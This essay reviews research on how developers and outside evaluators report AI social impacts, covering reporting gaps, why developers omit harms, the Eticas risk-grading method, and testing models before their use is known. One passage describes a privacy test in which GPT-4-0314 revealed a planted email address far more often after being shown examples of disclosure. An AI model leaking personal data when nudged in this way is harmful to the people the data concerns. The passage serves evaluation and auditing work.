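In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outside evaluators. The scores measured how thoroughly each source reported evaluations of Solaiman and colleagues' seven impacts of a base system. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result without enough explanation, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand how the evaluators got the result. The average was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outside evaluators.

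| Dimension | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Results from outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

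The two averages are not quite comparable. A developer who said nothing about privacy got a zero for it, whereas an outside study of bias apparently got no zeros for the six subjects it never set out to cover. The published counts allow a rough correction. Developers' release reports account for 186 × 7 = 1,302 scores, of which 873 were zeros, and their later publications add another 220. If none of those 220 was a zero:

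developers' average without zeros ≈ (0.77 × 1,522) / (1,522 − 873) ≈ 1.8

On this estimate, developers explain their results less fully than outsiders even on the subjects they cover, but much of the original gap comes from subjects they leave out. The scores also rate detail, not quality, so a thorough description of a badly designed stereotype test could get a 3.

Only 15 of the 186 developer reports (8%) mentioned the labour of preparing data and moderating content, and no outside evaluators covered it. They test popular models most, especially American ones, so a little-known model may have no detailed evaluation at all.

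Reuel and colleagues found that reporting had declined, particularly on bias and environmental impact. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for early models such as Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The average score for environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. The average for bias was less steady, rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. These averages depend partly on which companies released models in a given quarter, so comparisons within one company are more informative.

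### Hard to measure, or left out on purpose?

A developer may leave out figures because it doesn't know how to measure something or because it prefers not to publish the result. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 10 people from for-profit and non-profit developers and heard both explanations.

Environmental impact is the clearest case of developers choosing not to report a harm, because they used to report it. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Emissions are also hard to measure because they depend on where the electricity comes from, and some firms that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are. But a developer could still state what hardware it used and for how long, so others could estimate the emissions.

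The explanations overlap for bias. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations exist for it. Some do exist, as the 465 results from outsiders show, but the interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest that many are unsuitable. Another interviewee said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Better tests would help the first developer but would probably make little difference to the second.

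Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and labour mainly to a lack of reliable methods. This explanation is more convincing for privacy than for labour. It is hard to establish everything a model has memorised from its training text, but a company can find out what it or its contractors pay data workers and how many hours they work. The psychological effects of moderating violent material are harder to measure, but Reuel and colleagues cite existing standards for fair online work that a company could report against.

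Sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets the most attention from both developers and outsiders. Interviewees linked this to the harm a toxic answer can do to a company's reputation, and one thought sensitive content was also easier to define. According to one interviewee, developers often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A disclosure rule could fairly quickly fill the gaps that exist because developers chose not to evaluate a harm. It would do little about gaps caused by poor methods, and might encourage companies to publish whatever number is easiest to produce.

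The study had only 10 interviewees, mostly from Europe and North America, so it can show that both kinds of gap exist but not how large each is.

### From a taxonomy to an audit

Most harm taxonomies only list harms. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how Eticas, an auditing company, also tries to grade the risks on its list, which has 70 specific risks in 10 categories. For each risk, an auditor identifies the ways it can arise, designs tests for them, calculates a rate, converts the rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and gives a grade from A to E.

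They demonstrate this with leaks of personal information, using published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The tester places an email address in the conversation and then tries to get the model to reveal it.

| What the tester shows the model first | Rate of disclosure | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1 |
| One example of a model revealing an address | 51% | 4 |
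| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

The model gets an E because the grade is based on the worst result. The auditors add the label "systemic" because two of the three tests reached severity 3 or higher. An average of 45% would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model's protection worked only until someone made a slight effort to get around it.

The severity thresholds address the practitioner's question about when a number becomes problematic, but they are judgements. Eticas assigns the highest severity when a model discloses information from the conversation in 60% of attempts. The threshold is 30% for information from the training data, because the person it concerns may not know that the model has it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt. They keep most of their other thresholds private, so outsiders can check this example but not most of the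 method.

Leaked email addresses are also unusually easy to measure, because an address either appears in the output or it doesn't. One of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about phone numbers, saying that the usual problems with tests did not arise for things that anyone can observe directly. For representational harm, Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that auditors need to analyse content and consult the communities concerned. It could still be possible to get from a risk to a grade, but people would first have to agree on what to count and then on how many stereotypes should result in an E.

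### Testing a model before it has a use

Wang, Selbst and colleagues argued that tests of a model alone can't adequately reveal concrete harms. The third step of measurement, saying which outputs the score describes, helps explain why. A general-purpose model has no natural set of outputs until people use it.

Suppose a model includes a stereotype in 10% of the children's stories it writes and in 0.1% of its contracts. The rate for any collection of requests is:

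overall rate = (share of stories × 10%) + (share of contracts × 0.1%)

A benchmark with equal numbers of stories and contracts would give a rate of about 5%. That is half the rate for a publisher of children's stories and about 50 times the rate for a law firm that only drafts contracts. Neither the publisher nor the law firm could learn much from this single figure, but both could use separate figures for stories and contracts. The calculation therefore counts against overall scores more than against testing models early. Separate figures would still be estimates, because the publisher's customers may ask for stories unlike those in the test.

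They would also describe only the sentences. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) shows how researchers can go further once they have chosen a use. The study tested whether language models give different advice to users who say they are autistic. The researchers built scenarios around 12 documented stereotypes. To check that each scenario measured the right thing, they confirmed that the models' advice changed when a user claimed to have the stereotypical trait or its opposite. They then interviewed people about the results, because advice that takes account of autism might feel supportive to one person and patronising to another, and the output alone can't show which. In terms of the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues described, the study combines a test of capability with evidence from human interaction, though interviews about advice can't show what happens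 to someone who follows it for a year.

Figures on training energy and data workers' wages don't depend on how a model is used, and often only the developer has them. Postponing all assessment until a product exists would give developers another reason not to publish these figures.

A provider and the publisher could share the work of measuring stereotypes. Harvey and colleagues recommend that researchers publish tests in separate parts that practitioners can adapt, and state clearly what each test is meant to measure. A provider could release its definition of stereotyping and its instructions for annotators but keep its test questions private, so that they don't end up in training data. The publisher could then apply the same definition to its own stories. It would have to check again that the test worked, preferably by asking some of the families who read the stories.
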